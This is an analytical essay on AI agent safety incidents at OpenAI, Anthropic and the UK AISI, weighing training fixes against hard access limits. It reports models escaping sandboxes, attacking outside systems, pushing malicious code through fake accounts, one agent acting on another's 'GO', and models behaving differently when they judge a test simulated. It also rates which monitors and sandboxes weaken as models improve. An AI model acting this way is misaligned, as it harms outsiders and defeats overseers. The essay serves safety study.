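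A simulation can't fully settle the matter, because a model that says it is in one is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems right here, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification in real incidents, where it was wrong. A developer that excuses the behaviour in simulations because the model thought it was being tested would have to excuse the real incidents too.

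Misconfiguration explains why the models could reach outsiders, but not why Mythos 5 carried on despite good evidence that they were real. AISI's case is even harder to blame on configuration, because the internet access was intentional. The configuration and the model's behavior also need separate fixes. Sealing the sandbox would have protected the outsiders in Anthropic's cases, but it would not have changed the model's tendency to carry on, and approved partners were using that model without cyber safeguards.

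### What each organisation changed

| | Infrastructure and monitoring | Training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More isolated sandboxes, tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of agents' reasoning | Rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken; exercises in distrusting unauthorised instructions |
| Anthropic | Stronger isolation, live blocking, rules for outside testers | Repair or removal of exercises that reward misbehaviour; more alignment training |
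| AISI | Tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable | None, since it tests other developers' models |

Both labs therefore changed their infrastructure and their training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI's technical report also lists pretraining among the stages where it is working on alignment.

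Anthropic's rules for partners address the errors behind its own incidents. Under these rules, testers should confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed and the task can be solved. They should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a model that discovers the claim is false has no instruction to stay within the limit.

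Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It had already frozen changes to all of them for about a month in April, and found problems in more than 10%, such as tasks that were broken or that rewarded cheating. To see what such exercises do, it trained a model on 80 flawed ones. In simulations, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, as it had been to a lesser degree before this training. The experiment shows that flawed exercises can produce this behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5, for which Anthropic found no single root cause.

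Later models do better but still need external limits. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the situation was simulated, so their rate in a real situation could be lower or higher.

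The AISI incident raised the same doubt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside AISI's investigation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed on whether newer models did better because of their training or because they were aware of being tested.

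AISI has resumed most of its testing. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI had made all three promised changes by the start of October.

### The case for hard limits

A limit on access works regardless of what the model tends to do. An agent with no route to the internet cannot attack an outside company, however reckless the model is. Nobody has to predict how the model will behave in situations that no test has covered, which matters because Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Although its October investigation was about the model's faults, AISI (2026) also concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

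Human institutions rely on similar limits. A bank doesn't let one clerk both request and approve a large transfer, even a clerk it trusts completely. Ordinary precautions of this kind helped in AISI's incident. The maintainer reviewed the proposed code before accepting it, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment.

Limits on bank clerks work partly because banks check the people they hire, and clerks have jobs and reputations to lose. A clerk is unlikely to spend 34 hours looking for a way round the approval rule, or to share a discovery with a thousand identical colleagues. An agent may do both, so a limit that has worked for decades with employees may not be strong enough for agents. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

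### The case against relying on them

Agents are useful largely because they have access to other systems. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and OpenAI's sandboxes were connected to a software service for much the same reason. Cutting these connections would have made the tests safer but less like the attacks they were meant to imitate. Commercial agents pose the same problem, whether they answer Dana's mail or repair a live database. Once an agent is given a permission it needs, the limit no longer protects whatever that permission covers, and the outcome depends on the model's own behaviour.

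Someone also has to write the limits before the work starts. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because earlier experience with models trained for alignment had not suggested they needed the instruction. A developer can forbid deception after the first incident, but the next one may involve something nobody listed. Allowing only named actions is safer than forbidding named ones, since anything unforeseen stays blocked. However, it can leave tasks unfinished, as with CaMeL, whose fixed plans fail when something unexpected happens during a task.

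A model that behaves well can do so even in cases that nobody foresaw. Some of the OpenAI agents that found the others' messages refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". They had the same opportunity as the rest, so the refusal came from the model. In its September assessment, Anthropic argues more generally that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers and that Claude should behave appropriately when the others fail.

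But training doesn't offer much certainty either. Another OpenAI agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then took it after a fellow agent posted "GO". A model's tendencies can also get worse in one respect while improving in others. GPT-6 Astra left the decoys alone in OpenAI's test, but AISI reported in September that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (putting malicious code into software that other people use) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

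Relying on access limits is therefore most reasonable when the agent's job is narrow enough to do without dangerous permissions. As permissions widen, safety depends more on the model, and a 30% failure rate in a simulated emergency is a poor basis for granting wider permissions.

### Which safeguards weaken as models improve

More capable models don't affect every external safeguard in the same way. The difference depends on whether the safeguard has to outthink the agent.

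| Safeguard | As models become more capable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Weakens | There are more actions to check, and they are harder to understand |
| Monitor of the agent's written reasoning | Weakens | Convincing but false reasoning can mislead it |
| Sandbox that runs on complex software | Weakens unless the vendor keeps repairing it | A better hacker finds flaws that earlier models missed |
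| Written instructions | Could go either way | A better model understands them better but may still disregard them |
| Classifier that checks actions | Could go either way | The vendor can improve the classifier too, but harm spread over many steps is hard to recognise |
| Access that the agent never receives | Holds | There is nothing to misuse, provided the setup is correct |
| Backups and spending caps outside the agent's reach | Hold | They limit the damage whatever the agent attempts |

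Monitoring is the most worrying of these because both laboratories have just made it central to their response. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make frontier models possible to oversee are weakening. Agents can also act faster than staff can respond. When OpenAI's monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A monitor has to block actions like that before they run.

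More capable models also help defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models to look for weaknesses in their sandboxes, so they can repair the flaws these models find before an agent exploits them. Whether a sandbox gets stronger or weaker overall depends on who finds the flaws first, and the company has to fix every serious flaw because an agent needs only one that works.

Withholding access avoids this contest, but only if the setup is correct. Anthropic thought its agents had no internet connection, and a smarter model is more likely to notice when such an assumption is wrong. Keeping a password out of the sandbox doesn't help if the agent can find a copy elsewhere. Checking the setup before each run therefore matters more as agents improve, even for limits that no agent could break when they are set up correctly.

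Vendors can often use backups and caps to limit the damage from a failure. They may not be able to reduce *q* to one in a million, especially when nobody can measure a rate that low. But an agent that works on a copy of a database can ruin the copy several times without hurting anyone, and a spending cap of $100 limits the loss from a bad purchase to $100. This works well for deletions and payments but not for leaks, since no backup can retrieve Dana's salary file after a stranger has received it.
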